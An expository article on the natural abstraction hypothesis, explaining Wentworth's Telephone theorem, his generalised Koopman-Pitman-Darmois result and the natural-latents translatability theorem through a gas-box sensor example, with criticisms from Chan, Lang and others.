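# Natural abstractions: finding shared high-level causal structure in low-level data

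## What the natural abstraction hypothesis says

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that most physical systems can be summarized in far less than their full detail, and that many different learners, including people and trained neural networks, arrive at roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts to describe the world. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set it out in 2021 along with a plan for testing it.

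The standard example is a gas in a sealed, insulated box. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description lists the low-level variables, which are the position and velocity of each molecule. But predicting the pressure on the wall a minute from now takes only the amount of gas n, the volume V and the temperature T, because PV = nRT, where R is a constant. Temperature is a high-level variable, a single number that summarises the average kinetic energy of all the molecules. These three numbers are enough because each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about a molecule's direction. After enough collisions, an old measurement of a molecule's position no longer helps predict where it is, while the total energy of the gas remains the same.

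### The hypothesis and its parts

Wentworth developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong between 2019 and 2021. The first post, *What is Abstraction?*, starts with the example of a gas, whose pressure can be predicted very precisely from a few summary statistics without tracking the particles. The example leaves open which predictions a summary has to support. Without such a requirement, any piece of information would count as a good summary of something, because it answers some question. The later post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* adds the requirement that a good summary of a variable must keep whatever is relevant to things "far away" and discard the rest. Each variable has a set of neighbours, which can be defined by position in space and time or by place in a graph, and everything outside that set counts as far away.

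The 2021 statement of the hypothesis has three parts. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. For the gas, this means that a handful of numbers contains the information relevant outside the box, that the word "temperature" names one of them, and that a neural network trained to predict gases would learn to represent temperature too. Abstractability does not guarantee convergence, because the inhabitants of a very compressible world could still compress it differently from one another for reasons of history or biology.

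*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides the hypothesis into two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the redundant-information hypothesis is that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions well.

Universality has four parts, illustrated with a rotating gear. Claim 1a is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small body of information: some track the gear's rotation speed and some its temperature, but none track the thermal motion of one particular atom in it. Claim 1b is that the abstractions these systems use form a roughly discrete set. Claim 1a alone would allow a learner that tracks only the mixture ω^α · T^β of rotation speed ω and temperature T, and varying α and β would give a continuum of such learners, each with slightly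 different information. If 1b holds, learners settle on ω and T. Claim 1c is that general-purpose learners can acquire any natural abstraction once they need it, as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept from a few examples. Claim 1d is that both humans and machine-learning models use natural abstractions.

The strength of these claims depends on the word "most", and nobody has yet said precisely which systems it covers. Chan and colleagues report that Wentworth's candidate is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Until someone defines the class, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as an exception. Charlie Steiner has raised a different worry, relevant to 1b and 1c, that there may be too many near-identical natural abstractions for the idea to be useful, or that AI systems may learn too few of them.

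The redundant-information hypothesis also has four parts. Claim 2a is that every natural abstraction is a function of information that one can recover from many different parts of a system. For example, one can calculate the gear's rotation speed from the average velocity of the atoms in any small patch and the patch's distance from the axis, but not the velocity of a single atom on the other side. The converse of 2a is false. The mixture ω^α · T^β is as redundant as ω and T themselves, so redundancy alone cannot explain the discreteness that 1b requires. Claim 2b is that exact definitions capture this notion of redundancy. One definition involves resampling a system's variables one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others, and measuring the information about the initial state that remains in the final state. Another uses the smallest variable that makes all the parts independent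 of one another when conditioned on it. Wentworth told Chan and colleagues that he was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. Claim 2c is that most information in our universe is not redundant, and claim 2d is that this is due to locality, noise and chaos.

Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as partly mathematical, since one would like theorems about which learners acquire which summaries in which environments. Chan and colleagues reviewed his results in 2023 and found no theorem that implied any form of universality, established discreteness, or showed that the summaries are small. In their appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they call universality "ultimately an empirical claim". The claims about redundant information are more mixed, since a proof could settle whether two definitions of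 redundancy pick out the same thing but not whether the world's information is mostly non-redundant.

The informal argument for convergence is based on prediction. A mouse fleeing a cat doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise swamps the effects of those movements before they reach the mouse. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, and so would an animal with quite different aims. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, suggested to Wentworth that pressure might be a useful concept only for creatures that care about large-scale patterns, and useless to one that cared about the position of a single particle. Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for such a creature if it had to predict the particle's later position from earlier data on the gas, since pressure, temperature and volume are very nearly all that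 links the earlier state to the later one. This seems right when the two moments are far enough apart, but it would not apply to a creature that could follow its particle from collision to collision.

Another argument comes from how children learn words. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 15), Wentworth pointed out that there are something like 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples. Finding the right one by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures, but a baby needs only one or two. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word could mean. This is good evidence that humans share a stock of candidate concepts, but much weaker evidence about other minds, because humans also share a brain design.

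The hypothesis matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a neural network's internal activity represents. If it holds, a network that deals competently with trees should contain something that corresponds to "tree", and their task is to find it. The hypothesis also matters for alignment because it bears on how to describe what people want. Wentworth said on AXRP that he cares about his pants, windows and trees and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. An account of human values therefore has to use high-level variables, and an AI system can act on it only if it has those variables or some translation of them. In the best case that Chan and colleagues consider, human values are natural abstractions and AI systems learn them unprompted. Even if values are not natural abstractions, the hypothesis would still be useful if many of the concepts people use to talk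 about them are.

### Identical predictions from different internals

W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960) raised a philosophical obstacle to any claim of this kind. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "momentary stage of a rabbit". A rabbit is present exactly when its parts and stages are, so pointing can't settle which meaning is right. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers do and still disagree with each other, which he called the indeterminacy of translation.

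The same trouble arises for predictive models. Suppose two sensors sit in opposite corners of the gas box, and each reads either "hot" or "cold". The box is hot half the time, and each sensor is right nine times in ten, with independent errors. The readings then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One model has a variable for the temperature, and both readings depend on it. Another model has no such variable. It sets the first reading by a fair coin flip, and the second reading matches the first with probability 0.82. Both models give probability 0.41 to hot-hot, 0.41 to cold-cold and 0.09 to each mixed result, so no number of readings can favour one over the other. Yet only the first model contains anything that the word "temperature" could refer to.

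Two systems can make the same predictions using different concepts, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth gave the extreme case of a system that encrypts everything on the way in, decrypts everything on the way out, and still behaves optimally, even though everything in between looks like pure noise. Optimal behaviour alone therefore does not ensure that systems converge on the same concepts. Wentworth expects selection, whether by evolution or by training, to provide the additional pressure towards convergence, because it tends to favour solutions that occupy a broad region of parameter space or that keep working when the data change a little. An encryption scheme presumably does neither. He offered no proof that selection has this effect.

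### Bayes nets and latent variables

Going further requires some terms from probability theory, and the two sensors can illustrate most of them. T is the temperature, which we now treat as either hot or cold, and S₁ and S₂ are the sensor readings.

A Bayes net is a directed acyclic graph, that is, a set of variables joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started, in which each variable depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

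P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

In the first modeller's graph, an arrow runs from T to each sensor, so P(t, s₁, s₂) = P(t) · P(s₁ | t) · P(s₂ | t).

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

which means that to someone who already knows Z, learning X is no help in predicting Y. A "hot" from the first sensor raises the probability of a "hot" from the second from 0.5 to 0.82. For someone who already knows that the box is hot, that probability is 0.9 whatever the first sensor reads.

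The Markov blanket of a variable X is a set of variables B that screens X off from everything else in the model:

P(x | all other variables) = P(x | b)

In a Bayes net, the Markov blanket of a variable X consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄, the blanket of X₂ is X₁ and X₃. A whole region can also have a blanket. For example, the inside of a box affects the room around it only through the walls, so the history of the walls screens off the inside from the room. Wentworth uses nested blankets of this sort to define "far away".

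A latent variable is one that a model contains but nobody observes, and its job is to explain the variables that people do observe. If only the readings are visible, T is latent, and one recovers the distribution of the readings by summing over it:

P(s₁, …, sₙ) = Σₜ P(t) · P(s₁ | t) ⋯ P(sₙ | t)

The second modeller can always do without T, however many sensors there are, but the number of parameters then grows much faster. With ten sensors, the model with a temperature needs 21 numbers (one for T and two for each sensor), while an unrestricted table of the readings needs 1,023. A learner that prefers smaller models therefore has a reason to posit something like temperature, but it may not posit the same variable as another learner. Wentworth's later work addresses this problem with natural latents, which are latent variables that can also be recovered from each observed variable alone.

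### Measuring information

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σₓ P(x) · log₂ P(x)

A box that is hot half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. For someone who knows the temperature, a sensor's reading still has an entropy of about 0.47 bits because the sensor makes errors.

The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other:

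I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Each sensor carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the temperature. It carries only 0.32 bits about the other sensor, because both sensors add noise.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how badly a model Q fits a true distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Someone who treated the sensors as independent fair coins would lose 0.32 bits per pair of readings. This equals the sensors' mutual information, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if the variables were independent.

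Much of the theory of natural abstractions uses these measures, and Chan and colleagues point to two limits on what they can establish. First, the measures ignore how hard information is to compute. Cryptography relies on functions f that are easy to compute and invertible in principle, but that are believed to be impossible to invert in practice. The mutual information between X and f(X) is as high as it can be, yet a mind that stores f(X) cannot help one that needs X. Two systems could in this sense "have the same information" while neither could use the other's concepts. Second, redundancy depends on how the system is divided into parts. If two particles always sit on the same side of some origin, the position of either is informative about the other, so the pair contains redundant information. If the same pair is described by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles,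 the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, and that this singles out a preferred way of dividing the world into parts. But physicists use both descriptions all the time, so he would still need to explain why one of them should not count.

### What the data leave open about causes

The arrows in a Bayes net look like causes, but nothing so far entitles anyone to read them that way. For any two variables,

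P(x) · P(y | x) = P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y)

and so the graph X → Y and the graph Y → X can fit exactly the same distributions. An arrow from the temperature to a sensor, with a sensor that is right nine times in ten, yields the same joint probabilities as an arrow from the sensor to a temperature that matches it nine times in ten.

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and purely observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are equivalent because in all three, X and Z are independent given Y and generally dependent otherwise. In the collider X → Y ← Z, X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y. For example, suppose that a heater and sunshine occur independently and can each warm the box. When the box is hot, sunshine is more likely if the heater is off than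 if it is on. Observational data can therefore determine the direction of some arrows. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, where a collider counts only if no arrow directly joins its two causes.

To settle the rest one has to act on the system, or assume something about what would happen if one did. Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this. The expression do(X = x) stands for setting X to x from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes, and the factor for X accordingly drops out of the product:

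P(all other variables | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ), taken over every variable except X, with X held at x

Suppose someone holds a match to the first sensor until it reads "hot". The probability that the box is hot stays at 0.5 if the arrow runs from the temperature to the sensor, but would be 0.9 if the arrow ran the other way. It is also 0.9 for someone who sees the sensor read "hot" and doesn't know about the match. A causal DAG is a graph whose arrows are supposed to correctly predict the effects of interventions like this one, so two graphs that are equivalent as Bayes nets can make different predictions as causal DAGs.

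The definitions of redundancy in claim 2b use only the joint distribution of the variables, so two agents could satisfy them perfectly and still disagree about what would happen under an intervention. Interventions on high-level variables are also ambiguous, because they don't specify the low-level state. For example, heating a gas with a flame and stirring it with a paddle can bring it to the same temperature but leave its molecules in different states. The intervention do(T = hot) has a definite effect only if every low-level way of carrying it out leads to the same high-level result, or if somebody specifies which way to use.

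## Which information survives at a distance

Wentworth's requirement that a summary keep whatever helps to predict things far away led him to a theorem about which information can survive the journey. The theorem builds on the nested Markov blankets that he uses to define "far away". Suppose someone tries to infer the temperature of a toaster from the air a metre away. Let X₀ be the state of the toaster, and let X₁ be the history of a thin shell of air around it. The shell screens off the toaster from the rest of the room, because heat must cross it to get out. A larger shell X₂ screens off both the toaster and the first shell from everything further out, and one can go on adding shells in this way. Someone who knows X₂ then learns nothing more about X₃ from X₁ or X₀. In general,

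P(xₜ₊₁ | x₀, x₁, …, xₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

and a sequence of variables with this property is a Markov chain.

The layers can be moments in time as well as shells in space. In the box of gas, successive snapshots of all the molecules form a Markov chain, because the state at one moment screens off the past from the future. A causal DAG of the physical world gives a reason to expect such chains everywhere, since influences travel only through neighbouring places and times. But the results below use only conditional independences, so they imply nothing about interventions.

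### The Telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth compared such a chain to the children's game in which each player whispers a message to the next. The words usually come out scrambled, but the rough length of the message may survive, because each player passes it on reliably. He argued that long chains in general eventually keep only the information they pass on almost perfectly.

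Chan and colleagues later gave a precise version. Let fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ), the probability distribution over starting states that an observer of layer t should hold. This is a sufficient statistic for X₀, meaning a summary of Xₜ that keeps all its information about X₀. It is also minimal, because one can calculate it from any other sufficient statistic. They proved that fₜ(Xₜ) converges in probability to a limiting summary f∞ as t grows, which means the chance that the two differ by more than any fixed positive amount goes to zero.

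The proof starts from the fact that each layer gets its information about the start only through the layer before it, so the amount can never rise:

I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

This is the data processing inequality. A quantity that never rises and never goes below zero must converge, provided that it is finite to begin with. For any small ε there is therefore a layer after which the chain loses less than ε bits in total, however long it continues. Since Xₜ₊ₛ depends on X₀ only through Xₜ, the loss between layers t and t + s equals what Xₜ could still add for someone who already knows Xₜ₊ₛ:

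I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₛ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₛ)

When this is close to zero, X₀ and Xₜ are nearly independent given Xₜ₊ₛ, so P(X₀ | Xₜ, Xₜ₊ₛ) is close to P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₛ). But Xₜ screens off X₀ from Xₜ₊ₛ, so P(X₀ | Xₜ, Xₜ₊ₛ) is also exactly P(X₀ | Xₜ). Hence

P(X₀ | Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀ | Xₜ₊ₛ)

and far along the chain the summary hardly changes from layer to layer.

For variables with finitely many values, Leon Lang proved in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* that no information about the start is lost between two successive layers if and only if, whenever a state of one layer can occur together with a state of the next, both give exactly the same distribution over starting states. Wentworth calls this kind of equality a deterministic constraint. Some quantity computed from one layer always equals some quantity computed from the next, such as the length of a message or the total energy of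 an isolated gas.

### Two bits and a piece of string

Suppose X₀ consists of two independent fair bits. Each step of the chain copies the first bit perfectly and flips the second with probability 0.1. After t steps, the second bit differs from its original value with probability (1 − 0.8ᵗ)/2, which gives the following figures.

| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit differs from its original value | Bits left about the noisy bit | Bits left in total |
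|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

After ten steps, about 1.008 of the 2 bits of information remain, with 1 coming from the conserved first bit and about 0.008 from the second. The first step destroys 0.469 bits and the tenth less than 0.005. An observer at layer t is certain of the first bit's original value. For the second bit, the observer assigns a probability of 0.9 that the current value is the original after one step, and 0.554 after ten. In the limit, the summary P(X₀ | Xₜ) gives the value of the first bit and assigns equal probability to both values of the second.

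No two successive summaries in this example are exactly equal. For instance, 0.554 at step ten becomes 0.543 at step eleven. The theorem guarantees only that the differences shrink. Information can travel long distances without exact constraints, as an example in Wentworth's own post shows, although he sometimes wrote as if only exact constraints could carry it. In the example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. A single piece has an error of about 3.2σ, but the average of all the pieces has an error of just under σ. The average's error never exceeds σ, however many rounds follow, because the new errors cancel out better as the pieces multiply. Information about the first string therefore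 survives forever across the many pieces, even though no quantity passes exactly from one round to the next. Wentworth suspected that all constraints that become exact only in the limit involve averages of this sort, but he had no proof.

### The hope for exponential families

The theorem guarantees a limiting summary but gives no practical way to compute it. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth noted that calculating the distribution of some variables in a Bayes net given others is in general #P-complete, so no efficient method is known. P(X₀ | Xₜ) is also unwieldy, since it contains a probability for every possible starting state. He hoped to show that abstractions have a simpler mathematical form, and he looked for it in a classical theorem of statistics.

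Someone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution from n samples can discard the samples and keep only their mean and variance, which are sufficient however large n is. By the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, under some regularity conditions, independent samples from one distribution have a sufficient statistic of fixed size only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family. In such a family, the parameter θ and the data x interact only through a factor of the form exp[f(θ) · g(x)]. Gases at equilibrium are an example. The probability of a state with energy E at temperature T is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so estimating T requires only the total energy.

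Wentworth extended the theorem in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021). His version doesn't require independent samples, only that the variables form a sparse Bayes net, in which each variable interacts directly with few others. If D numbers summarise everything that the variables reveal about θ, then

P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp[f(θ) · Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ, paᵢ)] · ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ, θ₀) · ∏ⱼ P(xⱼ | paⱼ, θ)

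Here paᵢ stands for the values of Xᵢ's parents, θ₀ is an arbitrary reference value of the parameter, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add to 1. The index i runs over the ordinary variables, which depend on θ only through a sum with at most D components. The index j runs over the exceptions, which can depend on θ in any way. If no Markov blanket contains more than b variables, there are fewer than b²D exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates in which each output feeds two others, b is 6, so a three-number summary would leave fewer than 108 exceptions, even if the circuit had billions of gates.

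Wentworth concluded that most abstractions should have roughly this exponential form. That would have made them much easier to represent, because a few functions gᵢ and their weights would replace an arbitrary probability distribution. But the theorem is about estimating a model's parameters, while an abstraction is supposed to connect one part of the world with another. To apply the theorem to abstractions, he treated a system's initial state as θ and the result of resampling its variables many times as the data. As Chan and colleagues explain, this works only if the information that survives resampling is low-dimensional, and if the resampled variables still form a sparse Bayes net given the initial state. In 2022 Wentworth hoped he had a proof of the second condition. By March 2023 he had told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that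 the claim itself was false. The generalised theorem still holds, though a few of its regularity conditions need clarifying, but its relevance to abstraction is now unclear.

Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, describes a puzzle that the statistician Persi Diaconis drew from the classical theorem. Statistics is useful only if one can reduce masses of data to a few numbers, but the theorem seems to make this impossible unless nature follows very special laws that nobody really believes in. Wentworth instead concluded from the success of small summaries that most of the world has the special form the theorem requires. Diaconis pointed out that the dilemma can be avoided if the summary grows with the data or is only approximately sufficient. Wentworth expected his proof to carry over to approximate summaries, with small violations of its assumptions leading to small violations of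 its conclusion, but he gave no bound on how small. Without one, a useful but imperfect summary is weak evidence for an exponential family.

### Finite distances and large summaries

Lang commented on *The Telephone Theorem* that its mathematics seemed "pretty tautological". He reduced the theorem, uncharitably by his own account, to two points. The first is that P(X₀ | Xₜ) is enough to predict X₀ from Xₜ, which is true by definition. The second, that a chain cannot lose information forever, has some content but is far from describing human concepts. The summaries in Wentworth's examples, such as the energy of a gas or the average length of the strings, come from knowing how the particular system works, and Lang saw no general way to find them.

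Wentworth also noticed that the theorem keeps the thing to be predicted, X₀, fixed and moves the observer away from it, whereas he wanted a summary of a nearby object that is good enough for predicting everything far away. In the example with two bits, the noisy bit still slightly changes the odds of the output at every finite step, so a lossless summary of the start has to include both bits, no matter how distant the prediction. Leaving out the noisy bit loses only 0.008 bits of information after ten steps, which is clearly a worthwhile tradeoff, but the theorem has no rule for deciding when to accept such a loss.

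Relying on an infinite limit is a bigger problem, because ordinary abstractions are useful only over a certain range. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear, whose speed of rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information before it reaches another galaxy. The same thing happens if we add a third bit to the example that flips with probability 0.0001 at each step. After 100 steps, 0.92 bits of information about the third bit remain, while the noisy bit is essentially gone. After 100,000 steps, the third bit is gone too. The limiting summary f∞ therefore does not distinguish the third bit from the noisy bit, although the third bit is useful to anyone between those distances.

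Wentworth agreed with this objection and said that finite approximations had been a major focus of his work for a couple of months. He defended the informality of his earlier posts by saying that the right formal treatment would have to handle the finite case, and he had not wanted to polish the wrong one. He later said the finite case was harder than he had expected.

The proof does give a crude finite bound. If X₀ has an entropy of H bits, at most H/ε steps can lose more than ε bits each, since the losses can't add up to more than H. For two bits and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200 steps, while the actual chain has eight such steps. For a litre of air, whose entropy is of the order of 10²⁴ bits, the bound is too large to be useful.

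Wentworth also described to Chan and colleagues an unpublished version that works with finitely many variables and needs no chain. It starts with n variables that together carry information about a target Y and removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The total loss can't exceed H(Y), so at some step the largest possible loss is at most H(Y)/n. At that point, any single remaining variable is dispensable, so the remaining information is redundant. The hope is that interesting abstractions appear at such plateaus. But a plateau may also appear because no information about Y is left, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

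The theorem also doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small. If each step copied a million bits perfectly, the theorem would hold and the summary would contain all million bits. A gas that followed exact, reversible laws would never lose any information, because a complete snapshot at any moment would determine every earlier one. The claim that only energy, volume and the number of molecules survive therefore depends on noise, which in Wentworth's account is quantum uncertainty amplified by the collisions. The summary's small size has to come from facts about the physical world, as Wentworth accepted in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Elsewhere he had cited the Telephone theorem itself as showing that distant parts interact through a low-dimensional summary. When Chan and colleagues objected, he conceded that he had been overexcited. He said that physics had led him to assume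 there would be few deterministic constraints, and that this was arguably not true in general.

The summary also depends on which blankets one draws. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Blankets drawn along either beam preserve that beam's signal. Wentworth agreed and replied that abstractions can be local, so the episode belongs to a cone of air as a gear's rotation belongs to the gear. He also acknowledged that the Telephone theorem has no measure of distance, since one can pack the same blankets closely or loosely. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), he wrote that the Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and proposed a new result as a possible replacement. His definitions based on resampling and on natural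 latents don't need blankets.

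## Natural latents: when one model's concept translates into another's

The two modellers of the gas box agree about every pair of sensor readings, but only one has a variable for the temperature. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which agreement about observations is enough to connect the variables inside two such models. These conditions don't involve an infinite limit.

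Suppose that two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models share at least two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, which usually stand for parts of the world at different places or times. Both models give this pair the same distribution:

P(x₁, x₂ | Alice's model) = P(x₁, x₂ | Bob's model)

The agents may disagree about everything else, and they may explain the pair with different latent variables, Λᴬ in Alice's model and Λᴮ in Bob's. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is translatable, meaning that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so its value can be worked out from the value of Bob's latent. She can't look inside his model, so the guarantee has to hold whatever latent he uses. Bob's latent couldn't determine Alice's if it were an unrelated coin flip, so Wentworth and Lorell require both latents to account fully for the connection between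 X₁ and X₂.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if the two are independent given Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

Mediation holds to within an error ε if the true distribution is close to one that factorises in this way:

D( P(λ, x₁, x₂) ‖ P(λ) · P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ) ) ≤ ε

With two observables, this KL divergence equals I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that X₁ and X₂ still share for someone who knows Λ.

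A latent is redundant if each observable alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In the approximate version, little uncertainty about Λ remains for someone who sees either observable:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

Wentworth and Lorell's example of redundancy is the colour of a bike, which can be read off any small patch of a picture of its frame. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or approximately. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, and the pair (X₁, X₂) perfectly mediates between X₁ and X₂. It is harder to find a variable that carries enough information to mediate but little enough to be redundant.

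In the gas box, the temperature T mediates perfectly between the two sensors because their errors are independent. But one reading leaves 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about T, so T is a poor natural latent between two single sensors. With ten sensors split into two groups of five, T still mediates perfectly, and one group's readings leave only 0.043 bits of uncertainty, so T is a good natural latent between the groups.

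### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, any information found in both X₁ and X₂ must also be in Λ.

The exact case has a short proof. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these equal Λ′. For any possible value v of Λ′, it follows that

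P(Λ′ = v | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ) = P(Λ′ = v | λ)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given λ, then, Λ′ takes one value with certainty, which makes it a function of Λ.

For the approximate case, let ε₀ be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing X₁ and X₂ respectively. Wentworth and Lorell argue with diagrams. They start from X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which holds to within ε₀, and hang a copy of Λ′ on each end:

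Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′

Each copy adds at most its own uncertainty, ε₁ or ε₂, to the diagram's error. Λ now mediates between two copies of the same variable, and these are independent given Λ only to the extent that Λ determines that variable.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers a proof without diagrams. One can get the same bound from the rules for entropy in two steps. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ splits into a part that X₁ would remove and a part that it would not:

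H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁) ≤ I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + ε₁

The part that X₁ would remove can only grow if X₂ joins Λ′, and hence

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ ε₀ + ε₂

Adding these up gives H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose unknown bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates perfectly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and even then the uncertainty is at most 1 bit. A numerical calculation gives H(median | second batch) = 0.058 bits.

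The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0.058 bits. Using 0.058 for both errors would give a looser bound of about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it twice. Every other mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator. It also determines every other redundant variable because it mediates, which makes it the largest redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values. In the approximate case, knowing one leaves only bounded uncertainty about the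 other.

For example, suppose the temperature of a gas is a natural latent between two well-separated chunks of it. One can tell from either chunk whether the gas is hotter than 50 °C, so that fact must be a function of the temperature. A complete record of the gas between the chunks mediates between them, so it must determine the temperature.

This result applies to the gear that Chan and colleagues used to illustrate discreteness. The mixture ω^α · T^β of its rotation speed and temperature is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent because it leaves part of the connection between patches unexplained. This rules out the continuum of mixtures, but ω alone and T alone are ruled out for the same reason. A natural latent over these patches must contain the information in both ω and T. The pair (ω, T) is natural, and so is the pair (ω · T, ω / T), which contains the same information. The information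 in the latent is unique, but that doesn't explain why people divide it into a speed and a temperature.

### The translatability theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X₁ and X₂, that Λᴬ mediates between X₁ and X₂ in Alice's model, and that Λᴮ does so in Bob's. Alice can then guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

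The "if" half follows from the minimality result, since Bob's latent is a mediator and any mediator determines a natural latent. The "only if" half holds because Bob can choose any mediator, including X₁ or X₂ itself. X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂ because, once X₁ is known, X₂ reveals nothing more about it, and the same argument works for X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

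The second modeller of the gas box made one of these choices by using the first reading as his latent. That reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the temperature. If he modelled the two groups of five sensors in the same way, his latent would be the first group's readings, which leave only 0.043 bits. His model would then contain something that the word "temperature" can refer to, although he never added a variable for it.

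The theorem has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise she could use a constant, which contains no information but translates perfectly because it is a function of anything Bob might have. The two models don't specify how Λᴬ and Λᴮ are jointly distributed, but this doesn't matter because the bound ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂ uses only Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy errors, each of which comes from a single model.

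The guarantee runs in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the whole of X₁, he can work out Alice's latent, but she can't recover his. The guarantee also places no limit on how hard the translation is to compute. An encrypted copy of X₁ mediates as well as X₁ does, so the theorem covers Wentworth's imagined system that encrypts all its inputs, with decryption as part of the translation. The theorem therefore answers Quine's worry for natural latents only in principle.

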